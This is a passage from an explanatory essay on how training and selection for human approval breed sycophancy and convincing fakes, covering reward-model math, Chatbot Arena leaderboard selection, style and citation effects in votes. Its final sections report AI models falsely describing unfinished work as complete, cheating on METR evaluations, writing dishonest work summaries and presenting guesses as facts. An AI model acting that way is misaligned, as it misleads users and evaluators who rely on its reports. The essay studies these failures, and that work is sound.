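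Strong optimization can reverse the effect of light optimization, because a few very high rewards can dominate the weights. For example, suppose a model agrees half the time and every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% earn 0 and 1% earn 5. Corrections earn far more on average, and agreement falls to 40% under light training ($b = 0.5$). But it rises to 97% under strong training ($b = 2$). A trial with only light training would have suggested that training reduces sycophancy.

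The rewards come from raters' choices between agreeing answers and corrections. If the reward model fits those choices exactly, it gives agreement the higher average reward when the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement are positive. A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee this. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99.9% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.33 and corrections get the higher average reward.

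Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

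Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even while knowing that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake, which makes the agreeing answer a convincing fake. The researchers conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, but they have not tested this.

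They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it, which is 1.7 points at $b = 2$ in the example above. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement with false beliefs, and training against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes.

### Leaderboards based on human votes

Companies also use human approval to choose between finished models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote on which they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, not counting ties.

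In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and did not have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing the best of 27 is best-of-$n$ selection on human approval and applies about 4.8 bits of optimization. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

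Part of what a company gains by picking its highest score is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but random error is also why picking the highest score inflates it. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points, the best would score about 20 points above the average by chance.

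The advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for 20 versions in another. LMArena also objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about the size of the effect.

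New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from what voters like. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, although luck may explain part of this gap too. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This is a fair defense as long as the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful.

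Meta's Llama 4 Maverick put that assumption in doubt. In April 2025, an experimental version reached second place on the leaderboard. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, though the differences between scores were often small (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

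Meta had labeled the entry as experimental. It said the entry was one of many versions it was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

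### Style, tone and citations

To separate style from content, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the scoring formula. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of two models, the log-odds that voters prefer model A become

$$s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature sways voters. Length mattered most. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

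In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues studied how tone and emojis affect which chatbot answers users prefer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The number of emojis made almost no difference.

Those users know what they are voting for, and so do users who simply like long, cheerful answers. Style produces convincing fakes only when it makes a wrong answer look right, and these votes don't measure whether that happens. The correction may also remove some real quality, since an answer can be longer because it explains its reasoning.

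Citations that don't support their claims come closer to convincing fakes, since a reader has to open the source to check them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes votes on chatbots that search the web. In about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Voters favored answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29), but they favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Training a model on such votes would therefore do little to make it prefer supporting citations. This is only a correlation, though, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

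Other voters were more careful. *SciArena* (2025) found that voters on a similar site for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with fewer total citations and penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. A reader can notice such a mismatch without opening a source, so it is easier to catch than a citation to an irrelevant page.

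### Unfinished work reported as complete

An AI agent may take many steps that its user never sees and then report that the work is done. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, describes the model editing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model had not done that work. Anyone who relied on the draft would have accepted a convincing fake by mistake, since nobody asks for unfinished work labeled as finished.

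Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to evaluate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. METR recognized the cheating and did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who looked only at the results would have mistaken the cheating for real success.

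Few rates have been published, and they vary widely. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing a report by the AI company Anthropic, says that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models are therefore not necessarily worse in this respect. Both rates come from a test rather than ordinary use.

Evidence from actual work is less precise. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, in which the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's report on the later Claude Opus 5 notes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neither description gives a rate or shows that training for human approval caused the behavior. Automated graders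 that reward finished tasks could also cause it.

Companies can estimate such rates before release by running a new model on samples of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts made this way with the rates of misbehavior later observed in use, per 100,000 turns. The method also works with public collections of chats, so outside researchers can use it without a company's private records. Its main difficulty is simulating the tools an agent uses. This matters for false reports of finished work, because recognizing one often requires comparing the report with what the tools did.
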